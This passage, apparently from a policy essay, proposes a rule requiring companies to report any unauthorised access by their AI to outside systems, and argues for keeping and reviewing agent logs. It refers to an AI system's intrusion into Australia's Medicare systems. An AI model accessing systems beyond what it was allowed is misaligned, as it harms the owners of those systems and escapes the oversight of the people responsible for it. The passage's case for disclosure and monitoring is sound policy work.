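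A better rule would cover any unauthorised access to an outside system by a company's AI, whether or not it did damage, and would require the company to tell the victim as well as the regulator. Under such a rule, Australia might have heard about the Medicare intrusion long before September, depending on when OpenAI found out. Owners of other systems would also have a chance to look for the same traces. To notice an intrusion, a company has to keep records of what its agents do and have staff who read them and act on what they find.
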